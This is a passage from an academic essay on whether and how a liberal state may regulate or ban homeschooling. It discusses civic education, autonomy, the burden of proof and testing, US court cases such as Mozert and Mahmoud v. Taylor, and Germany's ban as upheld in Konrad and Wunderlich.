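The political theorist William Galston denies that liberalism commits a state to making people reflective. In "Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995), he traced one liberal tradition to the Enlightenment and its ideal of the examined life, and another to the Reformation, after which Europeans had to find a way to live with religious differences. He prefers the second. In his view, a state that promotes autonomy takes sides against citizens who live by faith or tradition, even though protecting such differences is a large part of liberalism's purpose.

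Galston still wants vigorous civic education. His liberal state protects children's lives and basic development, prepares them to take part in the economy and in politics, and teaches tolerance. By tolerance he means refusing to use state power to impose one's own way of life on others, which does not require doubting that way of life. He would thus let the state insist on facts about government and a fairly thin kind of tolerance, but not on sympathetic engagement with other religions.

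Galston's position is closer to Reich's than it first appears, because he also insists that people must be able to leave the groups they grew up in. He says a real right to leave requires some awareness of alternatives, the ability to assess them, freedom from anything like brainwashing, and enough skill to live somewhere else. The twelve-year-old may lack the first two, so Galston's principles might require her parents to let her learn a good deal about other ways of life, although they would not require her to consider adopting one.

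### Ebels-Duggan on choosing a child's worldview

Many political liberals think all children should attend the same kind of school, but in *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, Ebels-Duggan argues that their own principles support nearly the opposite. Her standard is that citizens must be able to accept a policy's justification without giving up their own beliefs. People who govern this way have what she calls "civic friendship", because they use the state's power together instead of against one another. A "reasonable" citizen values this relationship and recognises that others who value it will disagree with them about much else. Someone who believes every word of the Bible can be reasonable in this sense.

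She then describes four ways in which a school can treat worldviews:

1. Teach only the parents' worldview and suppress knowledge of others.
2. Teach about many worldviews while treating the parents' as true or best.
3. Present many worldviews neutrally.
4. Advocate one worldview that the state has chosen.

Ebels-Duggan doubts that any school can present values neutrally, especially to young children, though neutrality may seem the only approach that everyone could accept. If a teacher describes the army as one of many careers a pupil might enjoy, the lesson treats the choice as a matter of personal taste and so contradicts pacifist parents, who think joining the army is wrong. The same happens when a teacher treats religions even-handedly, since a seven-year-old will probably conclude that the teacher thinks them equally good. Because a "neutral" school therefore teaches a view that some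 reasonable parents reject, she concludes that the state should give these parents latitude to choose an education that treats their own worldview as true and tells children about others.

This latitude does not extend to hiding other views from children. Ebels-Duggan accepts Gutmann's argument that children cannot learn to value cooperation with people who disagree with them unless they know that such people exist and what they think. Information alone is not enough. Parents may tell a child what racists believe in order to condemn it, but a child who is taught about Hinduism in the same way will not learn to respect Hindus as fellow citizens. A religious teacher can show pupils how to think someone mistaken and still treat her with respect, perhaps better than a neutral teacher can.

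Ebels-Duggan lists "state sponsored and regulated home schooling" among the policies that might follow from the argument, without recommending any of them. Her doubts about neutrality extend easily from schools to homes. If a trained teacher cannot present religions neutrally, officials can hardly demand it of a mother who believes in one of them.

Her reassurance about respect applies less well to homeschooling. She says that reasonable parents will teach their children to value civic friendship because, by definition, they value it themselves. That is true, but it does not help an official tell which parents are reasonable. At home, there may also be no colleague or inspector to notice when a parent teaching about other faiths starts to teach contempt. The argument seems to support letting parents teach one worldview as true, with some check that the child also learns what other people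 believe. The twelve-year-old's parents do not hide other religions from her, so the question for them would be whether they teach her to respect the people who hold the "errors".

Ebels-Duggan also has a good reply to those who would require sympathetic engagement. Callan wants pupils to consider other people's beliefs as possible parts of their own future lives. But nobody wants a child to consider racism in that way, so everyone thinks education should place some commitments beyond revision, and reasonable citizens disagree about which ones. Requiring children to consider every view held by a reasonable citizen would not solve the problem. John Rawls, the philosopher most associated with political liberalism, imagined a man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass. The state should respect him as a citizen, but his neighbours need not encourage their children to consider living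 as he does.

### Do homeschooling families withdraw from politics?

Christopher Lubienski, an education scholar, argued in 2000 that parents who dislike the public schools can either leave or stay and press for change. He thought that homeschoolers, by leaving, make the schools less able to respond to citizens. *The Private Voice* (Dill and Elliot, 2019) examines whether homeschooling families see themselves as withdrawing in this way.

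Between 2013 and 2016 the researchers did 62 interviews with 35 families in 11 US states, usually speaking to a parent and at least one child of high school age. They recruited families through homeschooling groups, which passed on an invitation by email. Nearly all the parents they interviewed were mothers. Twenty-six of the 35 had a degree, 24 attended religious services at least weekly, 20 were Republicans and nine were Democrats.

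Religious and secular parents both complained that schools taught children to conform, particularly to one another, and thought that a child at home could learn to think for herself. One secular mother, a former teacher, said her daughters had escaped the "groupthink" she saw in girls at the public school. Dill and Elliot interpret such remarks through the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who described thinking as a conversation with oneself and feared that mass conformity would destroy it. On their reading, a family that leaves school to protect independent thought is making an argument about the public good. They call this a "private voice".

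Some of the families also took part in ordinary politics. A student whom Dill and Elliot call Martha Billings led a local chapter of Generation Joshua, a conservative civics programme for homeschoolers. The chapter sponsored debates between candidates in local elections.

The interviews are good evidence that leaving a school can be a political act, so Lubienski's contrast is too simple, but they are weak evidence that homeschooled children think more independently. Dill and Elliot recorded what families believed about themselves and had no comparison group of schoolchildren. Isolated families, which worry the critics most, were less likely to volunteer, as Dill and Elliot acknowledge. They also concede that homeschooling may only replace conformity to classmates with conformity to parents. The same secular mother answered "guilty as charged" to an imagined critic who said she had made her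 daughter what she was.

A mother who leaves the public schools in protest is expressing her own views. Gutmann is concerned with whether the daughter will later be able to speak for herself, including against her mother, and a parent's reasons for homeschooling cannot settle that question.

Merry and Karsten ask what the state would have to show before restricting parents' liberty for the sake of citizenship. They distinguish two ideas of citizenship. The weaker one requires people to know how the political system works, obey the law and respect others' constitutional freedoms, even when they dislike how others use them. The stronger one adds dispositions that keep political institutions working well. Merry and Karsten quote Kunzman, who doubts that state education departments could judge whether thousands of homeschooled children are able to step back from their upbringing. Officials would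 find it similarly difficult to judge the dispositions of a good citizen, so a state that relies on checking children individually can probably enforce only something close to the weaker version.

In the Netherlands, educational pluralism went unusually far but did not extend to the home. The constitution guaranteed freedom of education, the government funded public and private schools equally, and about 70 percent of parents chose privately run schools. Yet fewer than 250 children were homeschooled in 2006–07. Parents could win an exemption from school if they had a conscientious objection to the religious or philosophical orientation of the available schools, but not if they merely disliked the teaching methods. Nobody oversaw the education of exempted children.

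Merry and Karsten think this arrangement is inconsistent, because a country that values parents' freedom to choose should not refuse one choice based on conjectures about social cohesion. They would allow a restriction if the state could point to general harm to others or to evidence about a particular child. This standard protects parents from suspicion, but Merry and Karsten recognise that it also requires some oversight, since the state cannot get evidence about a child without checking on her.

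### Exposure in the courts: *Mozert* and *Mahmoud*

American judges have had to decide whether teaching children about ideas their parents reject interferes with the parents' religion. In 1983 the schools of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a new series of readers. Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's book. She spent more than 200 hours reviewing the series and listed seventeen categories of material she found offensive, including evolution, magic and pacifism. Some schools let children use older books until the school board ended the practice, and seven families sued. The trial judge ruled that the children could leave reading lessons and learn to read at home, but an appeals panel unanimously overturned the ruling, as Education Week (1987) reported.

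Chief Judge Pierce Lively, in *Mozert v. Hawkins* (1987), held that exposing pupils to an idea is different from making them affirm it. In his view, a school burdens a pupil's religion if it compels her to profess or deny a belief, or to do something her religion forbids. Hawkins County required pupils only to read and discuss the stories and listen to their classmates, and they were free to give biblical interpretations. Lively also distinguished civil tolerance from religious tolerance. A school may teach children to "live and let live", but it may not make them say that all religions are equally good roads to God. This is close to Galston's idea of tolerance.

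Ebels-Duggan thinks the argument about exposure did not address the parents' best point. Frost testified that her children could learn about other philosophies as long as someone taught them that the deeper ones were wrong. On this reading, the parents objected less to the information than to its apparently neutral presentation, which implied to them that the Bible was one option among many.

It does not necessarily follow from *Mozert* that a state could require the same readers at home, even if reading them in class does not burden anyone's religion. Lively relied partly on the fact that Tennessee parents could use church schools or teach at home, and the state's homeschooling law prescribed no curriculum. If the readers were required at home too, parents could no longer avoid them by homeschooling. The requirement might also compel the mother to teach the books herself. If she believed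 that God forbade this, she would be closer to the compulsion that Lively thought unconstitutional. Sending the child to an outside class would avoid this particular problem.

In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court gave religious parents much stronger protection. Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters in its elementary schools. It let parents withdraw their children from the lessons at first, but later stopped. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued. The Court voted six to three to order the county to give these parents notice and let them withdraw their children while the case continued. The county could keep using the books. Uddin (2025), in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, therefore reads the decision as a limited one about pluralism and the compulsory moral instruction of young children.

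Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, thought the lessons went well beyond exposure. The books presented same-sex weddings as occasions for joy, and if a child said that someone born a girl could not be a boy, the county advised teachers to respond that the comment was hurtful. More importantly, he said that courts should ask whether a requirement would substantially interfere with a child's religious development, and that exposure was "not the touchstone". The answer depends partly on the child's age and on whether teachers present the material neutrally or with pressure to conform. If the requirement would interfere in this way, the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order.

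The county's supporters argued that unhappy parents could always homeschool. The Supreme Court called this "no answer", because public education is a public benefit and teaching at home usually costs a family one parent's income. So a state cannot excuse what it does in its schools by saying that parents are free to leave. The Court did not decide what a state may require of families who have left public schools.

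Its reasoning still suggests how a court might treat a challenge to a home curriculum. A test on the structure of government looks safe. A neutral unit on world religions for a fifteen-year-old would probably survive, but an exercise that required a six-year-old to imagine happily belonging to another faith might well not. The parent's claim may be weaker at home, because the lesson involves none of the classmates and trusted teachers whose influence worried the majority, and the parent can contradict the book immediately. But a parent whom the state forces to teach the lesson could compare herself to the Jehovah's Witnesses whose children, the Court ruled in 1943, did not have to salute the flag.

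*Mahmoud* also makes it easier to challenge a single requirement than to reject all oversight. Alito explained that the doubt in *Yoder* about whether other groups could match the Amish applied to parents who wanted to withdraw their children from conventional schooling altogether, and that others might succeed in challenging a more specific requirement. Neither case helps a secular mother who thinks the state's civics syllabus is propaganda, because both concern the free exercise of religion. She would have to rely on the older and vaguer right of parents to direct a child's education.

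### Could regulation weaken civil society?

Even if the courts allowed a required curriculum, Glanzer would think it unwise. Liberal democracy depends on civil society, meaning the families, congregations and voluntary groups that the government does not run. He accuses Reich of underestimating the state's tendency to weaken civil society through regulation. He observes that authoritarian governments such as those of China, Cuba and Iran prohibit homeschooling, and that homeschooling emerged in Poland, Romania and other countries as they became democracies.

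The pattern is real enough, but it does not show that regulating homeschooling makes a country less free. Dictators try to control most things, including schools, and Germany requires children to attend school and is a secure democracy. Glanzer's concern about who would do the regulating is more persuasive. The officials who approved a list of books on values would work for a government that has an interest in what future voters think of it. Gutmann should share this concern, because her principle forbids repression by the state as well as by parents.

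The seriousness of the danger depends on what the state requires. A test on how citizens can vote a government out gives that government very little power over what they believe. An approved list of materials about the good life gives it more. Such a list would also make homeschooling families more alike, which is a loss if democracy benefits from their variety.

However, Glanzer's argument protects some homeschoolers better than others. Parents who share lessons with other families, or run a choir or a debating club, are building civil society, while a family that sees nobody adds little to it. A state that wanted the twelve-year-old to meet people of other beliefs could let her parents choose the setting and accept a debating club or a class at another congregation, as long as some of the people there did not share her faith.

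## Who should have to prove that home education is adequate?

A rule that parents must teach civics, or let a child meet people of other faiths, has little effect unless someone checks whether they comply. Usually nobody outside the family knows. When Moran surveyed American state laws around 2010 in *How to Regulate Homeschooling*, nine states did not require parents to give notice that they were homeschooling, and only 24 required any assessment of the child. Georgia required a standardised test every three years. Florida let parents choose between a test, a certified teacher's evaluation, a psychologist's examination and any other measure that parents and officials both accepted. In the other 26 states, officials would usually have had no test score or outside review to consult about a particular child.

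Most real cases therefore depend on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when nobody knows whether a child's education is adequate. If a family gives officials no evidence, the child may have to go to school when the parents bear the burden, but she stays at home when the state bears it. American law already puts the burden on the state when officials suspect parents of abusing or neglecting a child. Kunzman points out that this includes educational neglect, which officials can investigate under child-welfare law but have to prove, even in states that barely regulate homeschooling.

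### Is a homeschooling parent a parent or a teacher?

Under Reich's 2002 proposals, parents would have to show officials that their arrangements met the standard. He argued, in a passage Glanzer quotes, that if officials had to presume that every family was teaching well, they could rebut the presumption only by "difficult and intrusive means". He presumably meant measures such as interviewing the child and searching the home for schoolbooks, which seem more intrusive than an annual test or a folder of schoolwork.

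Glanzer objected in 2008 that Reich's reasoning would also let the state demand yearly or monthly reports from every parent in the country, since it is also hard for officials to find out whether parents are feeding and loving their children. Child-welfare law doesn't require such reports. Someone who accuses a neighbour of abusing a child has to bring proof, and Glanzer wants the same rule for accusations that a parent isn't educating one. He thinks that before a state regulates homeschoolers in general, it must show that most of them fall short of a clear standard, that some required curriculum works better, or that public schools do. He makes an exception for families who use publicly funded classes or activities, because taxpayers may ask what they are paying for.

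The reply defeats Reich's reason as he first stated it, since the state's difficulty in getting evidence is not enough to shift the burden onto parents. But the analogy with food and shelter has a weakness. Child-welfare law can wait for evidence partly because other adults see most children nearly every day, and teachers, as Moran notes, must report signs of abuse. Hunger and bruises are also fairly easy to see, whereas someone who meets a homeschooled boy in passing is unlikely to notice that he cannot do fractions.

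Reich rejected the analogy in his answer, also from 2008. He argued that parents have a protected authority over upbringing because of their duty to care for the child and the family's interest in intimacy, whereas compulsory schooling is justified by the state's interest in capable citizens and the child's interest in autonomy. In his view, a mother who teaches at home is both parent and teacher, but her protection as a parent does not extend to her teaching. He added that the Supreme Court took the state's power to regulate schools for granted in *Pierce* and *Yoder* without asking for proof that any school was failing. He therefore denied that he was presuming parents guilty, and suggested treating formal teaching as a privilege that the state may regulate.

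That seems right about the charge of presumed guilt. A mother needs a licence to drive her own children, and requiring one doesn't accuse her of anything. But the comparison works only if teaching one's own child is more like driving than like feeding, which requires no licence, and Reich and Glanzer disagree about that.

The courts have not fully settled this question either. In *Combs v. Homer-Center School District* (2008), Christian parents argued that a state's homeschooling requirements violated their constitutional rights. The court rejected the claim, according to a review by the International Center for Home Education Research (ICHER). Moschella (2026) complains that decisions on parental rights often fall short of what *Pierce* promised, so current law evidently gives parents less than their defenders want.

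Another of Reich's arguments does not depend on any view about the two roles. He says that nobody has good evidence on how homeschooled children do, because parents may decline to register and researchers can test only volunteers. To get that evidence, states would have to require registration and tests. Glanzer's rule makes this almost impossible, because the state would need evidence that homeschooling parents are failing before it could impose even these requirements. Glanzer might answer that the state could learn enough from the cases that come to light anyway, but those involve only families whom somebody has already noticed.

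### Testing what the child has learned

Kunzman doubts that officials could apply Reich's distinction, because they would have to separate a parent's role as teacher from her role as parent. He returns to Jeff, his imagined homeschooled boy, whose mother counts a trip to the grocery store as mathematics. If the state regulates schooling but not upbringing, it is unclear whether she must log the trip. Even if she does, the log shows only that they went shopping, not that Jeff can work out which brand is cheaper. Families that practise "unschooling", in which children follow their own interests, often with no formal curriculum, may have nothing to log.

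Kunzman proposes testing children's basic skills instead of monitoring what their parents do. Such a test gives the same result whether Jeff learned percentages at a desk or at breakfast, so officials don't have to decide which parts of family life count as school.

Kunzman also warns homeschoolers not to welcome the loss of the distinction between schooling and upbringing too quickly. Many of them would like a court to declare that teaching at home is simply part of raising a child, because the state would then bear the burden of proof. But if schooling and upbringing are one thing, a later government that wanted more control over schooling would have an excuse to control upbringing as well. Kunzman suspects that parents' privacy is safer in the long run if they accept modest regulation of schooling. The prediction is speculative, but anyone who relies on *Pierce* to protect all of family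 life should probably consider it.

What, then, may the state insist on? In Kunzman's account, a child's education should give rise to a legally enforceable requirement only under certain conditions:

- The requirement protects a vital interest.
- People broadly agree on what would satisfy it, which he calls "clarity".
- The state can measure whether a child has reached the standard and can do something useful if she has not, which he calls "capacity".

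He also considers how far enforcement would infringe other rights. The conditions are strict enough to exclude some of the most important things in a child's life. Every child has a vital interest in a loving family, but no law could define how much love is enough, and officials who tried to measure it would do more harm than good. Laws against physical abuse work better because people mostly agree on what abuse is and investigators can look for it.

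Reading and basic arithmetic meet all three criteria. Hardly anyone denies that children need them, and schools already use suitable tests. Even Glanzer, who opposes compulsory testing, thinks basic skills are the right standard for judging a family whom officials have reason to suspect. He cites a 1999 poll in which 92 percent of Americans agreed that homeschoolers should take the same assessments as public school pupils. In a review for ICHER, Milton Gaither, a historian of homeschooling, asks Kunzman at what age a child must read, given that some unschooling parents prefer to wait until she is ready, and what happens if she fails. He also asks whether the state may overrule parents who sincerely believe that girls should not learn to read at all. Kunzman's principles imply that it may, since a woman who cannot read has little chance of supporting herself. The question about age is harder,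 because people agree much less about whether a seven-year-old should be able to read than about whether an adult should.

Civics is a mixed case. Kunzman thinks theorists could perhaps agree on a core of facts about government and that someone could write a test for them, but he doubts that testing them would be worthwhile. Few theorists regard such facts as central to citizenship, and testing might crowd out the parts they care about more. Besides, only 27 percent of American high school seniors reached the "proficient" level in the 2006 national civics assessment, so a state that sent a child to school for failing civics could not promise that she would learn it there. That is a fair objection to compelling attendance but a much weaker one to a short test, which might at least prompt her parents to teach her about the Constitution. No test, however, can reliably detect the attitudes of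 a good citizen.

Autonomy fails more clearly. Kunzman accepts it as a moral right, by which he means an ideal to argue for but not enforce. But liberal philosophers disagree about what it is, and even Reich doubts that anyone can measure it in children. As a warning, Kunzman describes the case of Amanda Kurowski, a ten-year-old in New Hampshire whose parents disagreed about homeschooling her. A court sent her to public school, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2011. The lower court cited a counsellor's finding that Amanda "appeared to reflect her mother's rigidity on questions of faith". Kunzman asks how many ten-year-olds have a nuanced view of their religion, and whether the court would have worried if she had been rigid about the environment. The case arose only because her parents shared custody, but a legal right to autonomy would require officials to make such judgements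 about children whose parents agree.

Where no measure exists, assigning the burden of proof decides the case. The devout parents in the earlier example could not prove that their twelve-year-old was becoming autonomous, nor could the parents of most twelve-year-olds at school, and the state could not prove that she wasn't. Reich's rule and Glanzer's are both reasonable when the doubt is about whether a child can read, because a test can settle it. Neither works for autonomy. This is a further reason to prefer the outside class to any judgement about the girl's autonomy, since her parents can show that she attended.

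### Must a state check?

Kimberly Yuracko, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in "Education off the Grid" (2008) that states must regulate homeschooling, not merely that they may. If she is right, a legislature that leaves families alone has the burden of justifying that choice to the child.

Yuracko's article opens with an invented couple who teach their seven-year-old twins religious doctrine and nothing else. Farris (2013), in *Tolerance and Liberty*, replies that in 30 years of defending homeschoolers he has never heard of such a family. He founded the Home School Legal Defense Association (HSLDA), the movement's main legal organisation, so he has met many homeschooling families. But as Gaither explains in ICHER's review of the article, Yuracko's point was that the law in many states would permit parents to do this, whether or not any do.

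Yuracko's argument starts from the education clauses that every state constitution contains. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes (2017), which advises that state's legislature, gives Tennessee's as an example of a clause that only requires lawmakers to provide public schools, whereas most states' clauses also require some minimum quality. Yuracko reads the clauses, together with the court decisions on them, as guaranteeing every child an adequate education in basic skills. She argues that a state still has this obligation when it lets parents do the teaching.

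McDaniel gives the fullest account of Yuracko's argument. Courts sometimes hold a private body to the constitution when it takes over a government monopoly, and Yuracko says that homeschooling parents have a monopoly over their children's education, since a small child cannot go elsewhere. Courts also hold a state responsible for work it delegates. In *Griffin v. County School Board* (1964), the Supreme Court did not let a Virginia county evade its duties by closing its public schools to avoid desegregation and subsidising private schools for white children. On Yuracko's view, a state that permits homeschooling is delegating too. She also argues that parents cannot waive a child's right to a minimum education, because the right also protects everyone else who will share a democracy and an economy with that child. Yuracko suggests some form of required testing as the least invasive way for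 a state to meet its duty.

She adds that the federal guarantee of equal protection forbids a state to let families give their daughters a much worse education than their sons. McDaniel thinks no official could enforce this. A father might teach his son astrophysics because the boy loves it, and parents who did favour their sons could hide it by coaching them to do badly on the tests.

His reply to the argument about delegation is stronger. Virginia's white private schools replaced public schools that had closed. A homeschooled child still has a place at a public school, so the state has arguably kept its promise even if her parents turn the place down. The wording of some court decisions supports him. Under a 1981 Georgia ruling (reproduced in Center for Educational Equity, 2018), the state must give each child "an opportunity to acquire the basic minimum skills", and one can decline an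 opportunity. Yuracko would answer that the child goes without because her parents declined it. McDaniel replies that the law presumes that parents speak for their children, and that Yuracko has not shown why it should not do so here.

He also disputes the step about waiver. American employees cannot sign away their right to complain of discrimination, but nobody forces them to complain. Similarly, even if parents cannot waive their child's right to an education, that right might require the state to teach her whenever they ask without requiring them to ask. The analogy is neat but not wholly convincing, because the employee decides for herself whether to complain, while parents make the decision for a seven-year-old who never learns to read.

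Farris objects that the Supreme Court refused in 1973 to recognise a fundamental federal right to education, and that duties under state constitutions concern public schools. Gaither, reviewing his article for ICHER, agrees about the federal right and about Yuracko's lack of evidence for her picture of conservative Christians. But Farris wrongly accuses Yuracko of finding a constitutional duty to give every child "a liberal multicultural education". In the passage he quotes, she is describing Reich's view, which she calls political theory and not law. Her own constitutional minimum is much closer to reading and arithmetic.

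Another reply is that courts apply the rule about government monopolies to functions that traditionally belonged to the state, and education never belonged to it exclusively. Compulsory public schooling spread only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so if anything the state took over some of parents' work, rather than the other way round. Yuracko's abstract instead says that parental control over basic education "flows from the state", and Ashbrook's *Homeschooling and state regulation* (2007) objects that this makes the family a creature of the state.

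Moran shows that in 1642 Massachusetts empowered men in each town to inquire into every household and make sure that the children could read, and that Connecticut, New York and Pennsylvania soon passed similar laws. For reading, the colonists went further than requiring reports from every parent, which Glanzer offers as an absurdity. Some homeschoolers therefore take the historical point too far, such as Christopher Klicka, a lawyer for HSLDA, who wrote that for 250 years Americans left education entirely to parents and churches.

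Moran also finds a less attractive history. When many Catholic immigrants arrived in the nineteenth century, reformers built common schools partly to make the immigrants more like Protestants, and had the children read the Protestant King James Bible. In 1919 nineteen states banned the teaching of German. Moran concludes that a state should check whether a homeschooled child is learning enough and leave the method to her parents, which fits Kunzman's preference for testing results. This history also gives homeschoolers a better reason for suspicion than Klicka's, since they can accept that states have long checked on children and still fear what a majority may do with that power.

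The replies leave Yuracko with a weaker claim than she wanted. States clearly may check that home education is adequate, but whether they must probably depends on the wording of each constitution. Her case looks hardest to make in Tennessee, whose clause mentions only public schools. It looks easier in North Carolina, where an article called *Leandro's Limit* proposes rewriting the homeschooling statutes so that children taught at home also have the opportunity for a "sound basic education". Others still make the general claim that states have a duty to regulate homeschooling. The law professor Elizabeth Bartholet repeats it in *Homeschooling Rights* (2020), which proposes a presumptive ban. Sonia Muscatine derives the duty from the federal Constitution, and HSLDA answers her in *Parents' Say in Education Crucial to Maintaining Democracy for Our Kids*.

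McDaniel thinks advocates of regulation should drop the idea of a duty and rely on the state's interest in information. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that parents have a fundamental right to homeschool, so the state needs a compelling reason and a narrow law. Even then, he argues, the state could require parents to say that they are homeschooling, outline what they teach, and let the child take an occasional diagnostic test. He admits that he found no precedent naming such an interest, and infers it from the state's general powers and from the censuses that states have sometimes taken. On this approach the state bears the burden of justifying its law, as Glanzer wants, but it can meet that burden without first showing that any family has failed.

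### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Any check will miss some children and wrongly flag others. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 homeschooled children are learning far too little. The state gives all 1,000 a test that identifies 80 percent of the 50 but also flags 10 percent of the other 950.

| | Learning too little | Learning enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
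| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test flags 40 of the 50 children who need help, but it also flags 95 who are doing well. Only 40 of the 135 flagged children, or about 30 percent, need help, so an official who visits a flagged family will probably find nothing wrong.

Someone who reasons like Reich would compare this with having no test, when all 50 children might go unnoticed. They would argue that reaching adulthood unable to read is a disaster, while a wrongly flagged family may lose only a few afternoons. Someone who reasons like Glanzer would start with the 95 families who have done nothing wrong and must now convince an official that they are fit to teach their own children. They would also count the other 855 families whose children learn well, because those children had to sit the test too. Some of these families may have given up a curriculum they believed in to prepare for it.

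The check raises about 2.4 false alarms for each child it finds. Leaving aside the cost of the test itself, it is worth having if finding one child matters more than wrongly flagging two or three families. Most people would probably accept that trade if a flag led to a conversation and an offer of help, but many fewer would if it led straight to compulsory school.

The result also depends heavily on how many children are learning too little, which nobody knows. If only 10 of the 1,000 were, the same test would find 8 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so about 93 percent of the flags would be wrong. If 200 were, a third would be wrong. Glanzer thinks the state should know that the problem is large before it tests everyone, while Reich thinks it can't know without testing. A state could partly satisfy both by testing a random sample anonymously, with no consequences for any family, and then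 deciding whether to test everyone. But it would need a register to draw the sample from, so parents would still have to give notice.

Reich would compel school attendance only when a child repeatedly fails to make progress, which would reduce false alarms. Suppose the 135 flagged children took a second test with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's. It would flag 32 of the 40 correctly flagged children again, but only about 10 of the 95 wrongly flagged. Roughly three-quarters of the children flagged twice would then be correctly flagged, although the state would have missed 18 of the original 50. In practice, the same errors would often recur. For example, a boy with dyslexia may fail every year even though his mother teaches him better than any school would.

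Somebody then has to look at how she teaches him, and may be unsure whether it is adequate. Under Reich's rule, the doubt counts against her and the boy may have to go to school, while under Glanzer's he stays at home until the state can show that she is failing him. A legislature could require every family to register and take the test, as Reich wants, and still adopt Glanzer's rule when the evidence is unclear, because a mistaken ruling against her would deprive the boy of a good teacher.

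## Can a liberal state forbid homeschooling altogether?

A ban on homeschooling would spare officials most of these judgements. If every child has to attend a school, nobody needs to decide whether a particular mother teaches her son well enough. But a ban also stops parents who teach superbly, so the state needs a reason that applies even to good homeschooling, and Germany's courts think they have one.

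### Germany and "parallel societies"

Homeschooling has been illegal in Germany since 1919, according to DW's *European court rules against German homeschooling family* (2019). Parents must send their children to a state school or an approved private one, and officials rarely grant exemptions. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, describes the upbringing of children as "the natural right of parents" but puts the whole school system under state supervision.

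Fritz and Marianna Konrad challenged this duty in *Konrad v. Germany*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2006. They belonged to a Christian community and objected to sex education, to fairy tales about witches and dwarfs, and to violence among pupils. They wanted to teach their two children at home with materials from an institution that helps devout Christian parents. Its staff supervised the parents' teaching and occasionally brought families together, although the state did not recognise it as a school.

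The German courts refused to let the Konrads educate their children at home. The appeal court in Baden-Württemberg reasoned that compulsory attendance brings together children from all backgrounds, whereas the Konrads had openly said that they wanted to avoid regular contact with other children. It said it was not decisive whether home education worked as well as primary school. The Federal Constitutional Court added that society has an interest in preventing "parallel societies" based on separate philosophical convictions. In its view, integration requires both the majority not to exclude religious minorities and the minorities not to isolate themselves.

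This is close to Macedo's reason for valuing the common school, and it applies to good homeschooling as well as bad, since test scores cannot show that a child has spent years among people who disagree with her. But the German courts also told the Konrads that they could use a denominational school, where most pupils might share their faith. The state approves and supervises such schools, and their pupils still come from different households, but if these schools are acceptable, the law cannot be requiring classmates from all backgrounds. *Home-Schooling* (2022) similarly criticizes forbidding homeschooling in Israel as inconsistent and discriminatory, because families there can choose anything from sectarian religious schools to kibbutz education.

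German courts seem to give great weight to the time children spend together. ADF International, a legal group that campaigns against the country's homeschooling ban, describes an association that wanted to open two private schools combining weekly classes with learning elsewhere. By its account, the administrative courts accepted that the level of education was satisfactory but objected that pupils would spend too little time together during breaks and between lessons.

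### What the European Court allows and what it requires

The Konrads relied mainly on a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights that obliges states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in education. The European Court ruled that this duty comes second to the child's right to education. It noted that European countries disagree about homeschooling and left the choice to each state under its "margin of appreciation", the room the Court gives national authorities to set their own policy. The parents could still teach their faith after school and at weekends. The Court therefore declared the complaint inadmissible as "manifestly ill-founded".

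The decision supports the German theory less than its outcome suggests. Germany's Constitutional Court had said only that it was "at least not erroneous" to think home education less effective at producing tolerant citizens, and the European Court likewise called this presumption "not erroneous". Both courts deferred to the German authorities without requiring evidence that homeschooled children grow up less tolerant or less integrated.

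Dirk and Petra Wunderlich, from the state of Hesse, brought a harder case because the authorities had taken their children away. Since 2005 the couple had refused to register their eldest daughter at a school, and had paid the fines. In 2012 a family court gave the local youth office the parents' right to decide where their four children lived and went to school. The family then refused three attempts by officials to test what the children knew. On 29 August 2013 police officers helped carry the children out of the house one by one. The children spent three weeks in a children's home and returned after their parents agreed to send them to school.

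In *Case of Wunderlich v. Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that removing the Wunderlich children from their parents did not violate the right to family life. When the children were eventually tested, the results showed that their knowledge was not alarming, and a German court later ruled out a danger to their physical safety, which had been one of the reasons for removing them. But the judges assessed the authorities' decision by what officials knew in 2013. Officials knew so little partly because the parents had resisted the tests, and the father had told them that he considered children the "property" of their parents.

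Monk (2019) points out that *Wunderlich v. Germany* did not explicitly address compulsory schooling, only the measures Germany took to enforce it. The European Court treated the ban itself as settled by *Konrad* and similar decisions. Together the two cases allow a European state to forbid homeschooling but do not require it to. In *Konrad* the Court also said that a state may meet its duty through "private tuition of a satisfactory standard".

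The Court's firm requirements concern how a state enforces a ban. Officials need relevant and sufficient reasons to separate a child from her parents, and it is not enough that she would be better off elsewhere. They must also give the parents a fair chance to argue their case, consider whether a milder measure would work, and return the child as soon as they can.

Sweden and France have moved towards the German position without fully adopting it. Since 2011 Swedish municipalities have been allowed to approve home education only in exceptional circumstances, for up to a year at a time, and the government said that a family's religious or philosophical views would not qualify. Until September 2022 French parents had only to declare that they were teaching at home and accept inspections. Since then they have needed authorisation, which they can seek because of a child's health or disability,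 intensive training in sport or the arts, a family's travelling or living far from any school, or a situation particular to the child that justifies their teaching plan. France's Constitutional Council had upheld the new system in 2021, ruling that the constitutional freedom of education does not include a right to teach at home.

### Are schools better in principle?

In *The Prima Facie Case against Homeschooling*, the philosopher of education Randall Curren and his former student J. C. Blokhuis made a more general case against homeschooling. They claim that, prima facie ("at first sight"), common schools are better in principle, so anyone who prefers the home must explain why. They do not claim that every school is better than every home.

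Curren and Blokhuis, as Gaither summarizes them in a review for ICHER, argue that all children are entitled to equal public protection of their educational interests, so every kind of education should offer equal opportunities. In their view, a good education teaches history or chemistry as knowledge that people have built up together through evidence and reasoning, not just as a list of facts, and it brings together people who differ. One or two parents can hardly match a school, which can have a trained teacher for each subject and pupils from many families. They conclude that, particularly at secondary level, the state may presume that parents lack the competence to teach until they prove otherwise.

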